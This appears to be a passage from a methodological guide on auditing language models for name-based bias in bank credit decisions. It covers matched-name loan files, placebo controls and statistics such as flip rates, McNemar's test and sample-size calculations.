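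Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that audits should examine a model's internals as well as its answers. This is reasonable, because rewording the instructions or training the model slightly further also brought out a racial gap. A bank that uses a closed model through an online service can't inspect the model's internals, but it can repeat the name swap whenever its prompt or model changes, which would detect a dormant association once it began to affect decisions.

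### Do associations predict decisions?

Association tests are cheaper than full decision tests. If they reliably predicted decisions, a bank could ask a model what it associates with "Karahan" instead of testing it on matched loan files. Two studies from the summer of 2026 appear to have conflicting results on whether association tests predict decisions.

Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, measured associations through the probability that a model continues with a particular word. They gave the model a target word in a neutral sentence and recorded its score for each word on a list, such as "math", "algebra", "poetry" and "art". The relative association between target t and word v is:

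p(v, t) = exp(z(v, t)) / Σ exp(z(w, t))

Here z(v, t) is the model's score for v after t, and the sum runs over every word w on the list. The results add up to 1, so a word gets a high value only if the model scores it higher than the alternatives. In all three models tested, the method reproduced ten known human associations, including one that links pleasant words more with White-sounding American names than with Black-sounding ones.

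The measured pleasantness also predicted what the models wrote. For 398 words, it had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the ratings Mistral-7B-Instruct gave when asked directly. On film reviews, it matched Mistral-7B's positive or negative verdicts with an F1 score of 0.74, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

In these tests, however, the association and the task are almost the same. A model that links a word with pleasant words will rate it as pleasant. A loan decision is a different task, and the loan file contains other evidence. Hodel and colleagues compared their results for names with human associations but did not test whether those results predicted decisions about people.

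*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested decisions using Chilean surnames, including elite ones that are much more common in Santiago's wealthy neighbourhoods. Eight models divided 100 probability points among types of university and secondary school for someone with a given surname. Elite surnames received between 6 and 62 more points for high-status schools and universities than common surnames did. They also scored higher than rare surnames with no elite link in all eight models, so unusual spelling doesn't explain the gap.

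The same models then scored 192 invented profiles for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, with the surname changed and the evidence held fixed. The associations had almost no effect on these scores. In five models, the difference between elite and common surnames was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had the strongest association at 62 points, had an average score difference of 0.01. The other three models gave less precise or borderline results, with no consistent advantage for elite names.

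Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20. This is very weak evidence either way because there were so few models. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. Hardly any model favoured elite names in its decisions, so there was also little variation for the associations to predict. The low correlation matters less than the fact that models with strong associations treated elite and other names nearly equally in their decisions.

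Qwen 3.7 Max gave profiles lower scores when they included a surname. Compared with the same profile without a name, scores were 2.7 points lower for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. The model seems to have reacted more to the presence of a name than to its status, an effect that a comparison of only elite and common names would have missed.

*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) cites earlier work by Delobelle and co-workers, who found that bias measures taken from models' internal representations of words agreed poorly with one another and with the models' behaviour. Hodel and colleagues argue that older measures failed because they didn't compare each word with its alternatives. That may be right for questions like pleasantness, but an association is still different from a decision based on evidence.

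Association tests can help a bank choose which names to try. If a model strongly links a surname with crime, that name belongs in the swap test for fraud alerts. The swap test is still worth running when the association is weak, and even a strong association doesn't prove that the bank's decisions are biased.

### Sound estimates, different choices

Banks often ask a model to explain its verdict, and a reviewer may accept the explanation if every figure in it is correct. An experiment on investment choices suggests why this is risky. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) had eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, choose repeatedly between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either gained or lost $10. A good stock had a 75% chance of gaining $10, and a bad one had a 25% chance. The models had to work out from past results whether the stock was good or bad.

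If p is the probability that the stock is good, its expected payoff is 10p − 5 dollars. That exceeds the bond's $3 only when p is above 0.8, so each estimate of p determined the right choice.

Before each choice, the model saw a picture and described the memories it brought to mind. The model was told that the picture had nothing to do with the investment. Moving from the most negative to the most positive pictures still raised the share of stock choices by about 17 percentage points, even though the models' stated estimates of p hardly changed and stayed close to the correct values.

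The picture no longer had a significant effect once Zheng controlled for how positive the model's written memories were. This fits the idea that the associations a cue brings up affect the choice. The effect was weaker in the GPT-5 models. The estimates also shifted slightly when the question about p came directly after the picture.

Applying this result to loan reports is an inference, because the cues were pictures rather than names and the assessments were probabilities rather than written explanations. But the result shows that something irrelevant can change a choice even when the accompanying assessment is accurate. Suppose a model recommends £150,000 for Calder under the name Simon Hartley and £120,000 under Yusuf Karahan, and both reports correctly explain that customers pay sixty days after delivery. Each report looks sound on its own, and only comparing them shows that the payment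 delay can't account for the £30,000 difference.

Other explanations are false. In the vegetable garden example, Luna's explanation was that the text identified Sheryl Crow as an entertainer, but the text did not. A reviewer can catch that by checking the explanation against the document. The same check would find no error in the two Calder reports, because everything in them is true.

### Associations that fine-tuning adds

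Most of a model's associations with names come from its original training. A bank can add more through *fine-tuning*, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as past credit decisions. Fine-tuning can also change how the model responds on very different subjects from those in the examples.

In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples to answer requests for a bird species with names used only in the 19th century. Afterwards, the model behaved as if it were living in that century, citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and giving the number of US states as 38. In another experiment, they trained it to use the old German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia, and it began to answer questions on other subjects as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s.

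Betley and colleagues' tentative explanation is that old bird names are very unlikely from a modern assistant but natural from a 19th-century speaker, so training favours the 19th-century speaker. A model that sounded old-fashioned only when discussing birds would fit the examples equally well, but that rule is stranger and probably more complicated, and GPT-4.1 would have seen few if any speakers like that in its earlier training. The researchers explained the result after the fact and don't claim to be able to predict what a given dataset will do.

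Fine-tuning on ordinary business data can also have broad effects. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat found ideological shifts on unrelated topics after fine-tuning models on narrow datasets, including workplace policies and practical finance questions. The models' scores on a standard mathematics test changed by no more than one percentage point, so a routine check of ability could have missed the shifts.

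Zheng found a similar effect on investment choices. After training on invented positive financial news, GPT-4o-mini chose the stock 59% of the time, compared with 34% after negative news. Even after training on restaurant reviews, it chose the stock more often when the reviews were positive (51%) than when they were negative (42%).

None of these experiments trained a model on a bank's records and then swapped the names, so applying their results to such records is an inference, though a reasonable one. If a bank's past files contain many rejected companies with Turkish directors, fine-tuning could teach the model to link Turkish names with rejection, even if all of those companies had weak accounts. The link might then appear in fraud alerts or due diligence reports, even if the training data included neither. A bank that fine-tunes a model should repeat its name swaps afterwards and include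 tasks that the training examples did not cover.

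## Choosing the names and preparing matched documents

If a model offers more credit when a director is named Simon Hartley than when he is named Yusuf Karahan, the director's apparent origin is only one possible reason. The gap could also come from his apparent class, or from a detail left in the file that fits only one of the names. Careful preparation can rule out most of these explanations, which are much harder to separate once the results are in.

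### Several names for each group

A single name may have associations of its own, so each group needs several. *Signaling race, ethnicity, and gender with names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) gives ratings of 336 first names on 26 personal and social traits, and the ratings vary widely even among names of the same race and gender. With several names, a tester can drop each in turn and see whether the result holds. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested hiring, lending and medical triage with thirty names, five for each combination of three ethnic groups and two genders. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) used 200 names.

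The test depends on what readers infer from a name, and birth records show only who has it. The names therefore need a pretest in which people see each one alone and say what they infer from it. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) provides over 44,000 such judgments on 600 full names, covering race, citizenship, income and education. Respondents identified the intended race 85% of the time for names from their own group and 71% for names from other groups.

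Adding a surname can strengthen a first name's racial signal. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) cites a test in which a Black surname raised the share of people who read a Black first name as Black from 75.0% to 82.5%. When readers miss the signal, the measured gap shrinks, so a finding of no difference may only mean that the names signaled race too weakly.

Most published ratings come from Americans, and *Signaling ethnic-national origin through names?* warns that not every name gives a clear signal of national origin. A British bank should therefore ask both British readers and the model what "Karahan" and "Aydemir" suggest. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), all the audited models classified the names as intended. That confirms that the models detected the signal, but evidence that the names carry it in society has to come from population data.

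### What else a name signals

The best-documented complication is that names also signal social class. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected judgments on 1,000 names from 11,530 respondents in the United States. On average, respondents assumed that people with typically Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes than people with White names. Stating a person's degree did not remove the difference in perceived class between Black and White names, although a degree from a private Ivy League university made it much smaller. Stating a fact in the file therefore weakens a name's signal but may not remove it.

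Fryer and Levitt (2004), in *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, found that names had become a strong signal of socioeconomic status among Black Americans born in the previous two decades, which had not been true before. After controlling for circumstances at birth, they found no negative relationship between a distinctively Black name and later life outcomes. That finding is about life outcomes overall, so it doesn't rule out unequal treatment by a particular employer or bank.

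Matching on class by choosing names that suggest a higher class can weaken the racial signal. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) found that names more often given by highly educated Black mothers, such as Jalen and Nia, were less likely to be perceived as Black than names such as DaShawn and Tanisha. Gaddis also notes that most Black parents don't choose distinctive first names, so the most recognisable names are unrepresentative.

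Names also suggest age. Johfre (2020), in *What Age Is in a Name?*, points out that earlier name tests did not measure this. A name taken from 1970s birth records may have been even more popular in another decade. Giving every director the same birth date helps, though the experiment with degrees suggests it may not remove the age signal entirely.

Religion is harder to separate from national origin, because swapping Karahan for Hartley changes both. Comparing two Lebanese names reduces this problem. "Georges Khoury" suggests a Christian and "Hussein Khalil" a Muslim, so a difference in how the model judges them is harder to attribute to national origin.

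Researchers disagree about how much these extra signals matter. Butler and Homola, in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, defended the usual practice with an audit that used many aliases. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) also makes a strong argument for it. In a field experiment with 76 first names, race and sex accounted for nearly all the variation in how often employers responded to different names. Perceived class varies about as much among distinctive names of the same race as between races, so if it drove the responses, employers should have treated names of the same race noticeably differently. The paper concedes that some other feature closely tied to race could still be the cause, and its evidence is about employers, not language models.

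A bank can safely draw the narrower conclusion that the model offered less to Calder under these Turkish names than under these English ones. That justifies fixing the model, because a real applicant's name also carries several signals at once. To show that the model penalises ethnicity itself, the bank would need further tests with names matched on class, religion and familiarity.

### How the model receives a name

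Some differences between names affect a language model in ways a human reader would not notice. The model receives text as *tokens*, pieces from a fixed vocabulary that may be whole words or fragments. "Emily" may be one token, while "Emilee" may be split into "Emi" and "lee".

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked nearly half a million first names against the vocabularies of 12 models or model families. Only 4,052 names were single tokens in all 12. Among 7,469 fairly common names with clear group associations, 64.8% of White male names were a single token in at least one vocabulary, compared with 12.1% of Black female names. Group differences remained after adjusting for frequency and length. A test that compares Black and White names may therefore also compare names split into several tokens with names that are single tokens.

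To test whether this could matter, Nayeem and Rafiei paired names from the same ethnic group and gender. One name in each pair was a single token and the other was two or three tokens, but both had similar frequency, length and strength of association with the group. The researchers placed the names above identical short dossiers, including some for small-business loans. At a middle layer of three small models, they measured how strongly the model favoured adjectives such as "reliable" over ones such as "risky". They scored each adjective from −5 to 5 and averaged the scores, weighted by the model's probabilities.

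For loans, single-token names scored 0.051 higher on average than names split into several tokens. Two models showed this pattern and the third showed the reverse. At the models' final output, the average gap was still positive for loans but had changed sign for hiring. The study did not measure actual loan decisions and had no way to measure how often each name occurred in training text, so tokenization may reflect how familiar a name is to the model rather than cause the gap. It is sensible to check how each model splits the chosen names, then balance the groups or report single-token and split names separately.

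Name frequency is hard to match across languages because a name that is common in Turkey will usually be rare in English text. Within one country, a name's popularity among people of the same age is a useful guide, and *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* used it for its American applicants. For Calder, a rare English surname helps. If Simon Illidge does as badly as Yusuf Karahan, while Simon Hartley does well, rarity becomes a plausible explanation.

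Measuring the effect of script requires a separate name swap. Nayeem and Rafiei used only first names in unaccented Latin letters, so their results don't cover "Şahin" or "Юсуф". Comparing Юсуф Карахан with Yusuf Karahan changes only the script, whereas comparing it with Simon Hartley would also change the name's origin.

Finally, an invented director may share a name with someone real. The tester should search for each full name in sanctions lists, company registers and the news, then ask the model who the person is without showing it a document. Wang and Song found that models sometimes mistake made-up names for those of specific people. Even a mistaken recognition can bring in associations, so any name the model recognizes belongs in a separate test.

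### Companies and places

Testing whether a model uses what it remembers about a firm requires a real company name, while an invented name is better for testing how the model reacts to a name's sound or language. Using one of each in a matched pair of documents makes the result hard to interpret, because a famous company differs from an invented one in sector, size and reputation all at once.

Real companies need controls from the same sector and country, with similar size and fame. News mentions or Wikipedia views give a rough measure of fame. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) balanced 1,200 companies across ten industries and varied their region and ownership. They generated the list with GPT-5.1 and found no errors when they checked 200 entries by hand. If those entries were a random sample, the full list could still have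 an error rate of up to about 1.5%, or some 18 companies. A bank with a shorter list can check every entry.

"Northern Clay Tiles" is a useful control for Northern Rock Tiles because it keeps the region, the trade and the structure of the name but removes the reference to the failed bank. "Nationwide Tiles" would use the name of a lender that didn't fail, but the match is imperfect because Nationwide is larger than Northern Rock was.

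Places must match on the facts that may legitimately affect the judgment. Two towns need similar flood risk if an insurer is pricing flood cover, and similar property values if a warehouse is collateral. Rochdale is a reasonable control for Oldham because both are former mill towns near Manchester, while substituting Harrogate tests whether a more prosperous reputation helps. For a supplier's country, the control should have the same sanctions status and the same rating in the bank's risk policy, because replacing Spain with Iran, for example, would change the evidence.

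### Sentences, synthetic files and real files

One-sentence templates are the easiest documents to produce. Elbouanani and colleagues generated about 1,000 for each task. Each sentence made the correct answer clear and avoided facts specific to one company, so any name in the list would fit. Across companies, the bias scores from these templates correlated closely with those from real financial texts, at 0.94 for Llama 3 70B and 0.80 for its instruction-tuned version in English. However, the researchers had removed the company names from the real texts and rewritten sentences that contained other clues to the company. The result supports using templates in place of short texts edited in this way, but it is weak evidence about longer documents such as a forty-page loan file.

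Another option is to use real sentences, as *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) did with 98 from hospital records. A whole real file is more realistic, but it can still reveal its original owner's background after redaction. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which race was detectable in redacted medical notes. In Mr Karahan's bank statements, payments to a mosque or to relatives in Izmir could reveal as much as his surname does.

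Testers can control such clues by using synthetic files. Morla and colleagues wrote profiles of 40 to 75 words that left out names, pronouns, ages, locations, and any employers or schools that suggested a group. They then had a program flag possible slips for a person to check. One flag was a false alarm because the phrase "40-year-old" described a parking structure.

An underwriter rated their lending profiles 4.33 out of 5 for realism but only 2.92 for having enough information. The underwriter said one small-business case could not be decided without net cash flow, existing obligations, debt-service coverage (whether income covers loan payments) and details of the guarantor. For Calder, the best compromise is to invent a file with the same forms, length and level of detail as the bank's real ones, then check whether the result holds on a few real files.

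The model should also receive the files one at a time. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked models to rank four identical profiles under different names, and the models tied them every time. When asked openly what such requests were for, the models called them a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. That share fell to 2% when the profiles also differed in quality. The models may have tied the profiles only because the text was identical, not because they suspected a test. In either case, the ties don't show how a model would treat a single application.

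### Three versions of the evidence

Each file needs a version with clear evidence, one with mixed evidence and one with no evidence on the question. Nayeem and Rafiei's loan dossiers ranged from stable income and no missed payments to unstable income and several recent missed payments, with a borderline version in between. Morla and colleagues made borderline cases their largest category because a small shift in judgment is most likely to change the decision in those cases. The version with no evidence helps check whether the model is relying on what it remembers about the name or guessing from the group the name suggests.

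| Version | Calder's file | Sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Full accounts, cash flow and debts; £110,000 profit; no missed payments | Approve |
| Mixed | The same documents, but profit is down to £40,000 and two payments were three weeks late; a signed contract should raise sales | Approval, a smaller line or refusal could be reasonable |
| Silent | Application form, registration details and product list; no financial information | Cannot determine |

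An underwriter who doesn't know the purpose of the test should confirm these answers. Otherwise, a file meant to contain mixed evidence may omit essential information, as happened with the small-business case. The model must also be allowed to answer "cannot determine", because requiring a yes or no would force it to guess on the version that omits the needed evidence.

The three versions also show whether good evidence counts equally under each name, which it did not in Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment. For Calder, it would be a warning sign if the credit line rose more for Hartley than for Karahan between the mixed and clear versions.

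### Keeping each file consistent

Changing a name in some documents but not others can make a file inconsistent. If the application names Simon Hartley but the ownership record still gives every share to Yusuf Karahan, the mismatch is a good reason to flag possible fraud, and the tester might mistake the model's flag for bias.

Places and companies raise the same problem. Moving Calder to Harrogate while leaving an Oldham postcode creates a false address. Renaming the company "Calder Seramik İthalat Ltd. Şti." is worse, because "Ltd. Şti." is a Turkish legal form and the file contains a British company registration and tax number. Replacing the tax number with a Turkish one would make the borrower foreign, which changes the evidence. The solution is to keep the British registration and add a trading name to every version, "Calder Ceramic Import" in one and "Calder Seramik İthalat" in the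 other.

The general rule is to change every detail that merely repeats the name and keep every detail that bears on the decision. If a detail suits only one version and doesn't bear on the decision, it should come out of every version. Mr Karahan's birthplace, Izmir, is one such detail. A Simon Hartley could have been born there, but the unusual pairing might affect the model's judgment, and the bank doesn't need the birthplace to judge whether Calder can repay.

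Adding a phrase to only one version also causes problems. In an early design, Bellibatlu and colleagues mentioned English proficiency only for patients who had limited English, which also made those descriptions longer. They corrected this by writing "full English" or "limited English" in every version. The instructions to the model must match as well. In their pilot, a model declined one request, and the reworded replacement contained text that the comparison requests lacked, so they discarded the affected comparisons.

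### The matched Calder files

A small set could keep Calder as the company and Oldham as the town while using five directors: Yusuf Karahan, Kemal Aydemir, Simon Hartley, David Holroyd and Simon Illidge. Each has a five-letter first name and a seven-letter surname. Four more versions keep Mr Karahan as director. Two of them replace Calder's name with Northern Rock Tiles or Northern Clay Tiles, and the other two replace Oldham with Rochdale or Harrogate. Nine versions at three levels of evidence make 27 files.

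| Swap | Fields changed | Fields kept |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Name on the application, ownership record, accounts, bank letters and manager's notes; signature; email address; filename | Birth date, British nationality, home address, job title, 100% ownership, company name and town |
| Company | Name on the application, registration, accounts, bank statements, invoices and manager's notes; web and email domain; filename | Registration and tax numbers, founding date, products, eleven employees, director and town |
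| Town | Town and postcode in every document; dialling code; local authority | Street name, warehouse size and rent, company name and director |

All 27 files have the same £150,000 request, Spanish suppliers, sixty-day customer terms, dates and layout. Files at the same level of evidence also have the same financial figures and payment record. The registration number must not belong to a real company, and the rent must be plausible in all three towns. A program can compare each pair of files and list the differences, and any difference that is not in the table is an error.

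Every name must also appear with every file. Vohra and Ravikiran overlooked this in one part of their study and nearly reported a false effect. Rewording the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points relative to White applicants', but the two groups had received different applications. When the researchers compared the groups on shared applications, the effect was −0.01.

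This set is large enough to find faults in the files and show large effects. A conclusion about Turkish names in general would need more names and several different companies.

### Placebo swaps

A placebo swap changes the name but not the group, such as Karahan to Aydemir or Hartley to Holroyd. Changing Karahan to Hartley is evidence of a reaction to Turkish origin only if it shifts the verdict more than these swaps do. Vohra and Ravikiran applied the same idea to their rankings by giving applicants names from one ethnic group and gender and sorting them into pretend groups. Any gap between those groups shows how large a difference the design can produce by chance.

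A neutral change in the same position can also serve as a control. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted "White", "Black" or "standing" into otherwise identical text. Across five models, "Black" raised the average F1 score by 0.102 and "White" by 0.025, while "standing" lowered it by 0.008. Adding a word therefore doesn't by itself explain the increase for "Black".

Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend three controls for medical records: an unchanged copy, an irrelevant detail such as eye colour, and an invented nationality that tests the effect of a rare word. They count a group difference as credible only if it exceeds the largest effect of the three controls. In their small pilot, changing the patient from a privately insured White man to a Black woman on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, altered 6 of 24 decisions. Rerunning the unchanged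 record altered 5. The mismatched instructions affected some of these comparisons, so the figures can't establish the size of either effect, but they show how easily a tester without an unchanged copy could mistake the model's inconsistency for bias.

For Calder, the unchanged copy is Mr Karahan's file submitted twice, and the name Simon Illidge contains the rare word. An irrelevant detail could be the colour of the company van, which should not affect the credit line.

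## Running the swap and computing the result

Calder's 27 matched files contain only three pairs that compare Yusuf Karahan with Simon Hartley on the same evidence. To measure how much the names affect verdicts across its loan book, a bank needs hundreds of different applications, each submitted under both names. It also needs to know how often the verdict changes when the same file is submitted again unchanged.

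### Submitting the files

The bank should test the system it actually uses, with the same prompt, search tools, document format and settings. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the public AI institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also recommends reproducing the conditions of real use as far as is practical. In their résumé audit, Gao and colleagues asked for one-word answers and switched off the hidden reasoning of the GPT-5 models. That setup suits a comparison of 14 models, but its results are weak evidence of how a system behaves when it reasons at length before writing a credit report.

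A result for one model version is also weak evidence about the next. In the same audit, GPT-3.5-turbo favored White names, GPT-4o-mini favored Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no reliable gap.

A sound procedure has six steps:

1. Write down which names to compare, which outcome to count, how large a shift would matter, how many files to run and how to treat refusals.
2. Fix the model version, prompt, tools, settings and any web search results.
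3. Submit each file in a new session with no memory of earlier ones, so that the model never sees one application under two names.
4. Shuffle all the submissions, so that both names meet the same server conditions.
5. Run each file several times under each name.
6. Extract the verdicts with a program that ignores the name, and keep the full answers.

The written plan stops a tester from checking approvals, credit limits and interest rates, then reporting only whichever shows a gap. The tester can still change the plan if they report the change. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested whether a patient's gender affects how urgently models rank emergency cases. They set a 5% threshold for the flip rate in advance. After a pilot with two models, they revised the criterion for another hypothesis and reported the revision.

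Many testers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against this unless the model will run that way in practice. Suppose a model that answers in one word approves a file 55% of the time under the name Hartley and 45% under Karahan. At temperature zero it would always approve Hartley and never Karahan. If it approved another file 95% of the time for Hartley and 75% for Karahan, at temperature zero it would always approve both, and the 20-point gap would disappear.

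Averaging repeated runs reduces the randomness in the result without changing the model's behaviour. For a fixed number of model calls, adding new files improves the precision of the average at least as much as repeating runs on existing files. But the bank needs some repeats to measure the noise, and repeating a run takes less work than preparing another matched file.

### Three measures from one set of answers

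With one verdict per file under each name, every file falls into one of four groups. Let *a* be the number approved under both names, *b* the number approved only under name A, *c* the number approved only under name B, and *d* the number approved under neither. With *n* files in total:

- flip rate = (b + c) / n
- net shift = (b − c) / n
- approval ratio = (a + c) / (a + b), if B has the lower approval rate

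The *flip rate* is the share of documents whose verdict changes when the name changes. The *net shift* is the difference in average outcome between the two names. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) call the flip rate the *counterfactual flip rate*, and average it over every pair when there are more than two versions. They had 18 models assess call-centre staff from 3,000 real transcripts while changing details such as the employee's name or past scores. The models' flip rates ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%.

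The figures in this example are invented. A model judges 400 loan applications under name A, Simon Hartley, and name B, Yusuf Karahan.

| | Approved under B | Refused under B | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Approved under A | 300 | 26 | 326 |
| Refused under A | 10 | 64 | 74 |
| Total | 310 | 90 | 400 |

The approval rate is 81.5% for Hartley and 77.5% for Karahan. The net shift is 16/400, or 4.0 percentage points, and the flip rate is 36/400, or 9%.

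The next step is to work out how much the net shift could owe to chance. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, give the variance for paired verdicts, which leads to this standard error:

standard error = √{[flip rate − (net shift)²] / n} = √[(0.09 − 0.0016) / 400] ≈ 0.0149

The 95% confidence interval is 4.0 ± 1.96 × 1.49, or about 1.1 to 6.9 points. A tester who treated the paired results as two separate groups of 400 applicants would get an interval from −1.6 to 9.6 and wrongly conclude that the data showed no clear difference.

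McNemar's test asks whether the flips lean one way. If the name made no difference, a flip would be equally likely to favour either name. The statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 16² / 36 ≈ 7.1

Values above 3.84 occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and 7.1 corresponds to a probability of about 0.8%. Statistical packages offer several versions of the test. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) favour this simple form or a variant called mid-p over the "exact conditional" form, which gives 1.1% here.

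The approval ratio is 77.5/81.5, or 0.95. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb from US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency behind the rule is close to withdrawing its old hiring guidelines. The model passes easily, although the name clearly affects its verdicts. Karahan's approval rate could fall to 65.2%, about 65 fewer approvals than Hartley's, before the ratio reached 0.8. The ratio also depends on whether the tester counts approvals or refusals. The model refuses 90 applications under Karahan and 74 under Hartley, a difference of 22%.

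Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, encountered a related problem with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. GPT-3.5 scored each one from 1 to 5. The ratio favoured Black and Hispanic applicants when only a 5 counted as success, and White applicants when a 4 was enough. With a cut-off of 3, the groups were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise, and real differences in qualifications could have explained them. Swapping the names on the same files removed that explanation, and scores were then moderately higher for women and minorities.

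For credit limits or interest rates, the average signed difference serves the same purpose as the net shift. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also report an average that ignores the sign, which measures instability. If a model gave Karahan £5,000 more on half the files and £5,000 less on the rest, that average would be £5,000 even though neither name had an advantage on average. Amounts can also reveal effects that verdicts miss. A cut in Calder's credit line from £150,000 to £120,000 doesn't count as a flip if both reports recommend approval.

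### Separating flips from noise

Suppose the tester submits the 400 Hartley files again, unchanged, and 24 verdicts differ from the first run. That is a flip rate of 6%, so about two-thirds of the 36 flips in the name swap would have happened anyway.

The 4-point net shift still holds despite the random flips. These go both ways about equally, so they widen the confidence interval without pushing the estimate towards either name, and the interval of 1.1 to 6.9 already accounts for them.

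A name can change a file's approval rate without raising its flip rate, so subtracting 6% from 9% doesn't show that the name affects 3% of files. Suppose the model approves a borderline file 50% of the time for Hartley and 40% of the time for Karahan. Two runs under Hartley disagree half the time, and so do two runs with one under each name (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4).

A model's answers can vary between runs even at temperature zero, because small rounding differences can build up during the computation. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on 25,282 test questions with identical settings, and 1.3% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Changing the hardware or the serving software raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. Young and Matthews found that 0.4% of results changed when they reran Gemini 3 Flash. Because the rate differs between models and setups, a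 bank can't rely on a noise figure from someone else's test.

A high flip rate can also occur with or without a consistent shift in one direction. Kübler and colleagues compared two versions of Llama that used less precise arithmetic. One flipped 8.7% of answers with no detectable loss of accuracy, while the other flipped 9.0% and lost 0.79 points, a clear decline. In the emergency cases, Nemotron-3-Super changed its urgency rating for 43.8% of patients after the swap, but the changes were nearly balanced, with slightly more going against men than against women. When DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its rating, it rated the woman's case as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man's.

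The net shift is therefore better evidence of bias towards a name. The flip rate still matters to applicants, because someone whose loan depends on which run the bank used can fairly complain, even if the errors balance out overall.

### How many files to run

The number of pairs needed depends on the flip rate and on the smallest shift that the bank wants to detect:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × flip rate / (shift)²

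The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size. With a 9% flip rate, detecting a 2-point shift requires 7.84 × 0.09 / 0.02², or about 1,760 pairs. Detecting a 1-point shift requires four times as many. The invented test, with 400 pairs, had 80% power only for shifts of about 4.2 points or more.

Kübler and colleagues point out that examples on which two models always agree take resources to test but don't help show which model is better. By the same logic, a bank could drop applications that are certain to succeed or fail, but this changes what the result measures. If the tester somehow kept only the 36 files that flipped, the net shift would be 16/36, or 44 points, which would overstate the effect on ordinary applicants.

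Dropping the clear cases can also miss part of the effect. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied how models respond when a user disputes their answer. Models changed their answers several times more often near their decision boundary, but the items they were certain of still contributed about half of the total effect in the most affected cases. Names may affect models differently from arguments, but until someone tests this, it is safer to include extra borderline files, keep some clear ones and weight each type by its share of the bank's real applications.

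### Related files and many comparisons

These formulas assume that the pairs are independent. The pairs are not independent if the 400 applications are four versions each of 100 companies' files, because a quirk in one company's file can affect all four versions. If the name effects in versions of the same file have a correlation of 0.5, 400 pairs carry about as much information as 160 independent ones. Miller found that allowing for such clusters tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions about each passage.

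A simple remedy is to average the name effect within each company and treat each average as one observation. Gao and colleagues did the same with job postings, averaging the four pairs for each of 6,006 postings. They also recalculated the gap 2,000 times on random resamples of whole postings. Their main conclusions did not change.

Results also cluster by name. If five Turkish names appear on 80 files each, a claim about Turkish names in general rests on five names, however many files there are. A *mixed model* can estimate how much results vary both between files and between names. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) presents such models as a generalisation of clustered standard errors. With five names, the estimate of variation between names will still be uncertain, so the tester should also show the result for each name.

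*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the larger population those questions represent. A bank that wants to predict how the model will treat next year's applicants needs the population estimate and should accept its wider uncertainty interval.

Testing many names creates false alarms. If none of 20 names has any effect, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models, so the correction lowered their threshold to 0.36%, and the racial gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast were no longer significant.

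*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers two less severe methods and applies them to every comparison, including those a user might prefer to leave out. Holm's method compares the smallest probability with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, stopping at the first probability that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It suits a first search through hundreds of names, because a retest can weed out the false findings. Holm's method is better for supporting a claim that a particular name changes lending decisions.

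### Showing that a name makes little difference

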